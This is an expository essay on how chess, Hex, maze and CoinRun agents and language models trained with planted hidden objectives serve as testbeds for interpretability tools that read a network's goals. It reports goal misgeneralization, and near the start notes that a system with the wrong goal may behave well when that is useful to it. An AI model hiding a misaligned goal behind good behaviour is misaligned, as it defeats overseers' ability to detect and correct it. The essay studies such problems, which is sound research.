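# Chess, mazes, Sokoban and planted objectives as tests of tools that read a network's goals

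## What can be known in advance about a network's goal?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well, so developers choose the scoring rule but do not write the finished program themselves. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to work out what a network has learned, mostly by examining its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

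Goal-reading tools are interpretability methods that infer what outcome a network is pursuing. They are useful because a network's behaviour can be misleading about its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may miss its target because it lacks skill, and that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when good behaviour is useful to it.

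The output of a tool that reads a network's goals is hard to check. Suppose a researcher applies such a tool to a chess program and the output is "this network wants to keep its king safe". Finding out whether the output is wrong requires a ground truth, meaning a fact established independently of the tool, and a testbed, meaning a network and an environment for which such a fact is available. Four kinds of testbed provide a ground truth: chess and similar board games, agents that walk through mazes, networks that solve the puzzle Sokoban, and language models that researchers have trained to have a hidden objective.

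### Five things one activation could mean

CoinRun is a simple platform video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and picks up a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for picking up the coin. In a hypothetical follow-up, a researcher finds an activation inside the trained agent that rises steadily as the agent nears the coin, which any of five different things would cause.

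It could track the training reward, the signal that the training process increased. That signal is in the training code, not the network, but a network can learn to recognise when reward is near. It could belong to the learned goal, the outcome that the agent's behaviour and internal computation are organised to bring about. It could be an estimate of value, a forecast of how much reward is still to come. Many agents have a separate component for this, called the critic, alongside the actor that picks the moves. In game-playing networks, a value head and a policy head do roughly the same two jobs. It could be part of a plan, such as a count of the steps left to take. Or it could be a belief about where the coin is, which becomes more certain as the coin comes into view and which an agent that avoided coins would need just as much as one that collected them.

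All five rise together on the training levels, so the activation can't be matched to one of them without changing the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to lie, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Whether a coin was visible had no detectable effect on the critic's estimate. For this one agent, then, the training reward suggests that the goal is the coin, the value estimate suggests the wall, and the behaviour suggests moving right. A tool that inferred the goal from the critic would have been wrong about what the agent did on reaching the wall.

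This failure is called goal misgeneralization. A network competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, after training in which that goal and the intended one coincided. This can happen even when the reward is well chosen. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that should visit coloured spheres in a certain order keeps following an "anti-expert" along the wrong route even though its reward is negative. The learned goal therefore can't be inferred from the training reward alone, and it can depend on small details of the training environment. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made agents far more likely to go for the coin, although the reward function was unchanged.

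Plans and beliefs also need to be distinguished from goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) gives a formal model that separates goals, plans and actions. At each moment, an agent with a goal draws a plan from P(plan | state, previous plan, goal), and then an action from P(action | state, plan). The goal affects the action only through the plan, and several goals can lead to the same plan, so even a perfect reading of the next ten moves may not identify the goal.

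A false belief can also look like a strange goal. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly released OpenAI language model, walk to a goal square on a grid written out as text, and they reconstructed a rough map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This evidence is only suggestive, because in most conditions the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstruction, which therefore can't be exactly the map the model acts on. The results also depended on whether the activations were read before or after the model reasoned in text about its move. After the reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from about 75% to 60%, while accuracy in predicting the next action from the activations rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

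### What each setting supplies

In chess, the exact position of every piece is known. Chess engines, which play far better than any human, give strong evaluations of moves, and databases give the exact result of endings with few pieces. This makes chess excellent for testing claims about beliefs and value. It is less useful for testing claims about goals, because nearly everything a good player does serves winning, and ordinary positions don't separate a network that pursues checkmate from one that pursues, for example, a high number from its own value head.

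In a maze, the experimenter places the target and so knows where it is. More usefully, the experimenter can put two candidate targets in different corridors, such as an object and the corner where that object lay throughout training. This creates a discriminating case, a situation in which two candidate goals require different actions.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. It provides ground truth about a network's plans, because a researcher who claims to have read a plan can let the network play on and check whether its moves match.

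Even with planted objectives, which look like the most direct case because researchers choose the objective and write it down, the researchers know only what they intended the network to learn. Training may have instilled a narrower habit, a related one, or very little. This is the same kind of gap as in CoinRun, except that it lies between the trainers' intention and what the network learned, rather than between the reward and what the network learned.

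### Reading and intervening

Six methods recur across these settings. Three of them only read activations.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept, such as "the coin is on the left", from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the concept can be recovered from the activations, but it may also reflect the probe's own ability to learn. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the same kind of probe on random labels, which it could only memorise. They called the difference between its accuracy on the real and random labels its selectivity. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more flexible ones low. That matters for the grid-walking model, where a two-layer probe recovered up to 75.7% of the map and a linear one only 39.1%. Accuracy can also understate the difference between the real and random tasks.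 *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case where accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the random one, while encoding the labels with the help of the activations took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the random one.

The logit lens, a method for language models, multiplies an activation h from an intermediate layer by U, the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next word. The product, Uh, shows roughly what the model would answer if the computation stopped at that layer. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the method assumes the middle layers use the same format as the last one, which they may not. They also note that a word that appears early may play no part in the final answer.

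A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Unlike a probe, which finds only what someone thought to look for, it can find a feature that nobody had in mind. Someone still has to decide what the feature means, usually from the inputs that activate it most. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that appears in a model only after further training, though finding this feature doesn't establish that the model uses it.

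The other three methods involve changing something and measuring the effect. Ablation removes or zeroes a component. Barez and colleagues express the result as a necessity score, 1 − (performance without the component ÷ performance with it), and recommend comparing it with the score for random components of the same size. A large drop in performance shows that the behaviour depended on the component, but not what the component did. A small drop is hard to interpret because networks often hold the same information in several places.

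Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. The researcher might run the agent once with the coin on the left and once with it on the right, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the agent turns round. If it does, the activation affects which way the agent goes. The researcher still can't tell whether the activation represents a belief, a plan or a goal, because moving the coin changes the agent's beliefs and plans at the same time.

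Steering replaces a network's activations h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets its strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. A researcher can also set the activations by hand. If behaviour shifts as predicted, that is evidence of causal influence. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector may fail on another task, and may produce the right behaviour through a mechanism unrelated to the concept it is labelled with.

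### Present is not the same as used

The most common mistake with reading methods is to assume that a network uses any information it contains. As Belinkov describes it, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used training sets in which some property of the sentences never varied, so the property was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the trained networks. Belinkov also reports an experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations. How easily probes could read a property did not reliably predict how much erasing it hurt the model's performance. An agent that runs past every coin may well register where the coins are. A tool that treated this as evidence that the agent's goal is to collect coins would misread the kind of agent it was built to detect.

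Intervening is the natural remedy, but it has its own faults. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two that earlier work had identified. An erasure can be incomplete, so that the network still recovers the property, or it can damage other properties associated with the target. Null results are also hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues read a map from single layers of their model, but patching single layers at the same positions did not change its moves. Patching all layers together did, but only at certain other positions. They call these experiments preliminary, and nobody has yet shown that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

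### Is there one goal to find?

A more basic objection is that there may be no goal for the tools to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internals. A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the walk doesn't show whether it would still go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. Any description of its goal can be made slightly more detailed and still fit the same walk. Looking inside doesn't obviously help, because two systems (or two parts of one system) can pursue the same thing by different computations, and because part of a goal may lie outside the agent, as when a mouse searches for cheese but registers only something yellow.

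They add an experiment, which I find much weaker than the argument.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tried to predict from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Their predictions were no better than chance. But sorting points into two groups is hardly pursuing an outcome, and goal-reading tools mostly work on activations rather than raw weights. They also acknowledge that their classifier may be at fault.

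The argument has counterparts in the mathematics of inferring rewards from behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two kinds. The first is the choice of units, which doesn't affect the best behaviour in any environment, since a reward function R can be replaced by any αR + c with α above zero. The second comes from watching the agent in too few environments. An observer who can choose the environments freely can remove this second kind using only a small number of them. The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally, which is a strong assumption for a trained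 network.

Without that freedom, less can be known in advance. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that has learned exactly what each treatment does to its patients. It then meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Two internal models of the world fit all the system's past behaviour but favour opposite treatments for the new patients. Even though the system's goal is known in this example, uncertainty about its beliefs makes its next action impossible to predict. In other cases the observed behaviour does rule out some actions, and the paper derives the condition under which this happens.

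Researchers can still test a goal-reading tool despite these problems, because they don't have to settle what the network's goal really is. They can check the tool's predictions of what the agent will do on a level it has never seen, or when someone sets a particular activation to a given value. If two descriptions of a goal always imply the same actions, choosing between them changes no prediction. If they imply different actions in some situation, the experimenter can try to build that situation, as Langosco and colleagues did when they used a permeable wall to tell "go right" from "go to the wall". Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this more modest use, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Because of their objection, though, a good score shows only that the tool picked the best of the candidate goals researchers compared, in the situations they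 built.

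## Can chess show whether a network uses the concepts a probe finds?

A tool can correctly output "this network wants to keep its king safe" only if the network represents king safety and that representation affects its moves. Researchers have good evidence from chess programs for the first condition, but the second is much harder to establish.

### How an AlphaZero-type network learns

Much of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), and from networks of the same type. AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns only by playing against itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), although each game needs its own network.

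AlphaZero's network takes a position and gives two outputs. The policy head gives p, a probability for every possible move, and the value head gives v, the expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). AlphaZero also runs a tree search before each move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a version that ran 800 simulations per move in its training games. Each simulation follows a line of play that looks promising so far, applies the network to the position it reaches, and uses v to revise the estimates for the moves that led there. Moves that continue to look good get more visits. The final visit counts, turned into proportions π, are usually a better guide to the position than p.

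Training then changes the weights so that p moves towards π and v towards the result of the game. The policy part of the loss is −πᵀ log p, which is smallest when p equals π. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network starts generating the new games, and the cycle continues for a million steps.

The game's result is thus the only outside training signal, and it contains no information about material or king safety. The policy head doesn't learn from the result directly, because it is trained to match the moves the search ranks highest. The complete player combines a network with a search, so a concept that shows in its play could come from either.

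### Labels from hand-written formulas

To train a probe for king safety, a researcher needs thousands of positions with king-safety scores, which older chess engines can compute. Before neural networks took over, the strongest chess programs combined search with an evaluation function, a formula that added up scores for features the programmers thought important. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists 13 such terms in Stockfish, a free engine that leads most rating lists. Mobility, for example, counts the safe squares a piece can move to. King safety combines weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the attacking potential of the enemy pieces. Because code computes each term, researchers can label a million positions without human annotators.

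Some of these labels, such as the number of rooks on the board, are facts, but a king-safety score is the programmers' opinion about how to add up several dangers. Recent versions of Stockfish can replace the hand-written formula with a small neural network called NNUE, which makes the engine considerably stronger. Pálsson and Björnsson found that a weighted sum of the formula's terms explained less than half of the variance in the network's evaluations. King safety accounted for 0.086 of the variance in the hand-written evaluation but only 0.019 in the network's. Yet in positions where the two evaluations conflicted, the network's assessment of attacks on the king was often more realistic. The network probably measures king safety better than the label does, in which case a probe's low score would be due to flaws in the label.

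### What linear probes found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took their labels from Stockfish 8 and added 116 simpler concepts, such as forks and pins. They used positions from human games to train a linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the probe's weights forced it to use few of them. For numerical concepts, they scored the probe by r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared deviations from the mean). A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

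After 64,000 training steps, probes predicted Stockfish's total evaluation with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Many concepts became easier to read at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results. Probes became steadily better with depth at detecting whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search. But for threats and material imbalance, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues infer that later layers either discard this information after using it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

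Each of these concepts is a function of the position, which is the network's input, so no layer can hold more information about king safety than the input does. A layer can only make that information easier for a simple probe to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw input, and also on random targets. For many concepts, probes on the inner layers predicted better than probes on the input, so the network had partly computed those concepts.

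In 12 of the positions where predictions of Stockfish's total score were furthest off, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search continues until exchanges are over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe had apparently detected something real about AlphaZero, which counted as an error because the label described Stockfish.

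McGrath and colleagues also tried to connect the concepts to the network's output by fitting v̂ = tanh(w·c + b), where c is a list of concept values, w holds a weight for each, and v̂ is the prediction of the value head's output. When the only inputs were the differences in piece numbers, the weights settled near the pieces' textbook values after 128,000 training steps. With Stockfish's broader terms as inputs, material began to predict the value head's output at around 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility began to do so only at about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of the network before seeing these figures. He thought that the 16,000-step version misjudged material and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

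That agreement is striking, but it leaves open whether the network uses the concept. Material predicts who wins, so any accurate forecast of the result will correlate with material, however the network makes it. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation and that a probe may have found something that only correlates with the human concept.

How to intervene is also unclear. If a queen is pinned to its king, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check, so an experimenter can't change only whether the queen can be captured on the board. Changing the network's activations avoids that problem but may put the network into a state that never occurs in play and make its later layers produce nonsense.

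### Networks that never saw the concept

Researchers can also test how much a concept matters by training a network that has had no chance to learn it. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, did this with the network from Stockfish 15.1, which evaluates positions but has no policy head. They chose six concepts and trained one handicapped agent for each, discarding every training position in which that concept was present. This removed less than 14% of the data for any concept. Each handicapped agent then played 9,000 games against an agent trained on all the data. They measured the concept's importance by how much strength the handicapped agent lost in Elo points, the units of chess ratings.

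| Concept hidden from training | When it is present | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one side has a queen | 31.6 (±3.8) |
| Bishop pair advantage | Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 (±3.6) |
| Rook pair advantage | Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 (±3.4) |
| Knight pair advantage | Only one side has two knights | 10.0 (±3.8) |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each side has one bishop, on different colours | 6.7 (±3.3) |
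| Five pawns on dark squares | Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 (±3.3) |

Pálsson and Björnsson designed the last concept to be irrelevant, and its loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Even the largest loss, 31.6 points, is modest and corresponds to a win rate of 45.5%. The order mostly fits what chess books teach, including the high value of the bishop pair.

Pálsson and Björnsson then checked whether probe accuracy was related to a concept's importance in play, measured by Elo loss. They used a linear probe (ridge regression), a small neural network with two hidden layers, and a set of decision trees built with LightGBM. The correlation between accuracy and Elo loss was 0.69 for the linear probe, 0.68 for the trees and 0.73 for the neural probe. None of these is significant at the usual 5% level, because with only six concepts a correlation has to exceed about 0.81.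 They also tried to predict each concept's Elo loss from the other five, and plain accuracy gave an average error of between 8.8 and 9.8 points. Guessing the mean of the other five losses would have given an error of about 10.2.

The clearest failure was with pairs of minor pieces. Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair with almost the same accuracy, but losing the bishop pair took away twice as many points as losing the knight pair.

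Pálsson and Björnsson predicted Elo loss better when they probed each handicapped network for the concept it had never seen and subtracted that accuracy from the accuracy on the normal network. The difference was considerable for the queen and bishop-pair advantages but small for the less important concepts. A probe could detect a knight-pair advantage, for example, about equally well whether or not the network had ever trained on one. The difference correlated with Elo loss at 0.83 for the linear probe, 0.87 for the trees and 0.92 for the neural probe, whose average prediction error fell to 3.7 points. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a common baseline, didn't help.

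A side experiment showed that linear probes can also mislead by missing information that is present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, to compress a chess position into 32 numbers. During training, a linear probe on those numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even as the reconstructed board showed the queen more reliably. The information had to be in the 32 numbers, because the reconstruction had no other source. The neural probe's accuracy tracked the improvement in the reconstructions much better.

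These handicapped agents are the best evidence in chess that a probe's accuracy for a concept need not match the concept's importance. Elo loss doesn't directly measure use either, because it comes from a second network trained without the concept. If that network found a substitute that works nearly as well, the loss will be small even if the normal network relies heavily on the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that the discarded positions may also have taught other things. They checked for this by estimating how each agent valued its pieces. The agent that had never seen a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, as expected, but the agent trained without knight-pair examples overvalued the second knight. Removing rook-pair examples hardly changed the value of the second rook, though it lowered the agent's rating by 11.7 Elo points.

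### Forced wins in Hex

Tests of play can also target a single concept in a fully trained network. In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and the winner is the first to connect their two sides of the board with an unbroken chain. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied an AlphaZero-type agent that played Hex on a 9×9 board. The concepts it studied were nine local patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces can be joined through either of two empty cells, so if the opponent takes one, the player takes the other.

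Their control for the probes followed Hewitt and Liang's, but used shuffled boards instead of random labels. They moved the contents of every cell to a randomly chosen cell, using the same rearrangement for every board, and trained a second set of probes on the agent's activations for the shuffled boards. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original, so the label can still be worked out in principle, but a bridge no longer has its usual shape. The probes' selectivity therefore shows how far the agent's processing is suited to the real patterns. Selectivity was high for most concepts and lowest for two that occur along the edges of the board, which probes could detect easily on both original and shuffled boards.

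For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept. They connected the concept's pattern to the edges and arranged the opponent's pieces so that the game depended on it. The opponent then attacked the pattern, and the agent had to find the right reply or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help a player connect.

More surprisingly, success in play began to rise before probe accuracy did, and the full player, which includes search, passed more tests than the policy head alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network picks it up later, as it learns to imitate the search. Testing the complete player can therefore lead us to credit the network with a concept that only the search has found.

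The agent did worse with dead cells, which are empty cells that can no longer affect the result, whoever fills them. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it may not care about a wasted move that leaves the outcome unchanged, which would fit an agent trained only on results. But the probes also detected dead cells less well than other patterns, so the agent may not recognise them. These tests can't separate indifference, which would be part of the agent's goal, from a failure to recognise dead cells, which would be a gap in its beliefs. Tests on boards where filling a dead cell loses a winnable game would separate the two.

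Lovering and colleagues say they ran no counterfactual study. They didn't show, for instance, that the agent misplays the boards on which its representation of the pattern is faulty. They also acknowledge that an agent could pass every forced-win test by following one general rule, which is to interrupt a chain that is about to win. They have evidence that the agent represents the patterns and can play them correctly, but it remains open whether it plays them correctly because of those representations.

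### Does a concept survive a new starting position?

In Chess960 the pieces on each side's back row start in a random order, which makes memorised openings useless. The rules of movement and the strategic ideas stay the same, so a knight outpost, an advanced square where enemy pawns can't easily drive the knight away, is just as useful. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) uses this variant to examine a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search, but its Chess960 play is closer to amateur level.

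The probes were trained on standard positions that experts had labelled with six strategic concepts, then tested on 240 Chess960 positions, 40 per concept, annotated by strong players. Accuracy fell for all six concepts and all three kinds of probe. For knight outposts, a sparse linear probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, while for control of the centre a logistic regression fell only from 70.6% to 69.2%. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the falls in its detailed results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6.

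Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. That seems too strong, because the two linear methods still reached between 63% and 77% accuracy on Chess960, so a good part of what they had learned carried over. The two sets of positions also came from different games and annotators, and either difference could lower a probe's accuracy. Training and testing on Chess960 alone gave even lower accuracy for several concepts, which Lomasov and colleagues take as a sign that these positions are harder for the network. But training a probe on only 240 positions could also lower its accuracy.

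They also found that accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, and they describe the deeper representations as "alien". McGrath and colleagues saw similar declines for some concepts in AlphaZero and gave a simpler explanation: a network may use a concept in its middle layers and then not need to keep it in a form that probes can read. The Chess960 results fit either explanation. Changing the starting position worsens both the network's play and the probes' accuracy, but nobody has shown that one decline causes the other.

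### True of the position, true of the network

Chess engines can check explanations of moves as well as the moves themselves. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) try to explain in ordinary language why an engine rates one move above another. Their explanations consist of motifs, yes-or-no properties of a position written as short programs, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". Stockfish 18 plays out several continuations after the best move and several after a weaker one. A good motif is true of the positions that follow the best move and false of those that follow the weaker one.

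Some poor explanations would pass that test alone. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two groups well but explained very little. Press and Golubev therefore added a third group, in which the player follows a good continuation but makes one weak move and loses the advantage. These boards look much like the good ones, and the pawn is still on d6. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups, measured on 24 positions that the language model proposing it never saw.

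Language models scored poorly when Press and Golubev simply asked them for motifs, with Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring 3.1%. In their own method, BinProp, the model builds a library of motifs by testing each proposal on 200,000 positions, which raised the score to 29.6%. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the 95% interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, which would mean no preference.

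BinProp uses no activations, and Press and Golubev say their score doesn't test whether the motifs "reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". Stockfish's evaluations show that positions with a certain property tend to be better. Any other engine that ranked the positions in the same order would give the motif the same score, whether it used a neural network, a hand-written formula or a table of answers.

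The handicapped agents show how this could go wrong. Suppose the normal agent and the agent that never saw a bishop-pair advantage both make a move that leaves them with the only bishop pair. "It gains the bishop pair" describes both moves correctly, and Stockfish would confirm that the pair is worth having. The motif would get the same score for both agents, even though it is much less likely to explain why the second one moved, since that agent undervalues the second bishop.

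A goal-reading tool could pass the same kind of test using only knowledge of chess. If researchers mark "this network is protecting its king" as correct whenever the move does protect the king, a language model trained on enough chess books will do well without using any information from the network. Networks that depart from good chess in a known way make a fairer test, because a tool that reads the network should give different outputs for a normal network and a handicapped one.

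## What do maze-solving agents reveal about competing goals?

Chess positions rarely distinguish between two candidate goals, but in a maze researchers can do so by moving one object. Besides their CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a maze game in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and uses a simpler maze layout in its own experiments.

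### Cheese in the corner

In the main version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner, while the walls changed from level to level. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. A mouse heading for the cheese would have made the same moves and earned the same reward on every training level as one heading for the corner, so more training on those levels could not have distinguished the two goals. When the cheese is elsewhere, the two routes usually share a first stretch and then fork. At test time, the trained mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

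Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region at the top right, and varied the size of that region. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but location still influenced it until the region was quite large. This surprised them, because in a larger region the cheese is no longer always in the corner. With a region of 5×5 squares, a mouse that went to the corner and stopped would usually miss the cheese. But heading for the corner is still right for most of the walk, and only the last few steps depend on where the cheese is.

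A mouse that misses the cheese may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have lost the skill to find its way. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of its path τ under two explanations. The first, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), averages over agents that pursue various rewards R, each with a prior weight η(R). The second, p_dev(τ), averages over "devices", which are fixed policies that pursue nothing. If the path earns little reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev, they call it goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's old location was agent-like. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck from a new starting point. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the mazes researchers mostly go by where the mouse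 ends up.

### When does the mouse choose the cheese?

The most detailed study of such an agent is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It examines one of Langosco's networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers and was trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. The researchers ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the maze had a decision square, where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the top-right corner.

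The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of runs, so this network pursues a single goal much less consistently than the one trained with the cheese fixed in the corner. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on three distances to predict which runs would end at the cheese.

| Information given to the regression | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
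| All except the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| All except the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances was greater. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, which makes sense because it measures how much the maze differs from the training mazes. The effect of straight-line distance is stranger, since an efficient cheese-collector would count steps and ignore straight lines that run through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the goal of reaching it.

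The evidence for that last effect is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance makes the regression only 0.7 percentage points worse. When the fit was repeated on 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, the effect was zero in three and had the opposite sign in a fourth, though each fit used only about 550 mazes.

They conclude more broadly that the network has several goals and that context selects between them. The blog post that first described the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), connects this to shard theory, the view that training leaves an agent with several drives, each strongest in situations like those where it once earned reward. They argue that "go to the 5×5 region" would not by itself have maximised reward in training, so the network can't have learned just a single goal that happened to fit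 the training reward. A commenter replied that hardly anyone holds the view they were criticising, that training selects reward-maximising goals and other factors only break ties between them.

However, the regression doesn't show that the mouse has two goals, because a single goal that weighted both cheese and the corner according to distance would produce the same numbers. In some mazes, the mouse also heads confidently for a dead end that is neither the cheese nor the corner, so a tool that could only answer "cheese" or "corner" would be wrong about those mazes. The team had expected to find those two goals and at first dismissed other outcomes as exceptions.

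### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Each layer of a convolutional network has channels, which are grids of numbers laid out roughly like the input image. A layer about halfway through this network has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose positive values were located at the cheese and moved with it. Most of their experiments use one of these, channel 55.

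The researchers used activation patching to test whether the 11 channels carry the location of the cheese and little else. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the 11 channels' activations into a run on the first, and checked whether the most likely move at the decision square changed. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the move should not change when the second maze has different walls but the cheese is in the same place. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place.

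So the channels affect the mouse mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location. The contrast is also weaker away from the decision square. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, move probabilities shifted by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random one. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. According to the blog post, these results are weaker than expected under the hypothesis, but an average over all squares can hide a few large changes at the squares that matter.

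### Steering the mouse, and where it failed

Mini and colleagues next wrote a false cheese location into the network by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It sometimes ignored the false location, as it sometimes did the real cheese.

The researchers measured how well they could steer the network to a target square with a normalised path probability, (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t), where π₁ to πₜ are the probabilities the network gives to the t correct moves towards the target. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all possible targets was 0.647 when they changed only channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of registering cheese that they hadn't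 found.

These figures are averages per step, not success rates. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1% of the time. The true rate varies a great deal because some targets were far easier than others. Mini and colleagues also removed the cheese from the mazes for this measurement, so the scores don't measure how often the mouse would choose a false location over real cheese.

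The further a target lay from the route between the mouse's start, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner, the harder it was to send the mouse there. When the team copied in channels from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. In the comments on the blog post, one team member guessed that retargeting in the largest mazes would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but they had not run the statistics.

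They also steered the mouse with a "cheese vector". To compute it, they placed the mouse at its starting square and subtracted the network's activations without the cheese from its activations with the cheese. They then subtracted this vector from the activations wherever the mouse went. At the starting square, this restores the activations of a maze without cheese, but elsewhere it is not guaranteed to give a sensible result. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese, whereas random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behavior incoherent. Adding the vector had no effect on how often the mouse went for the cheese.

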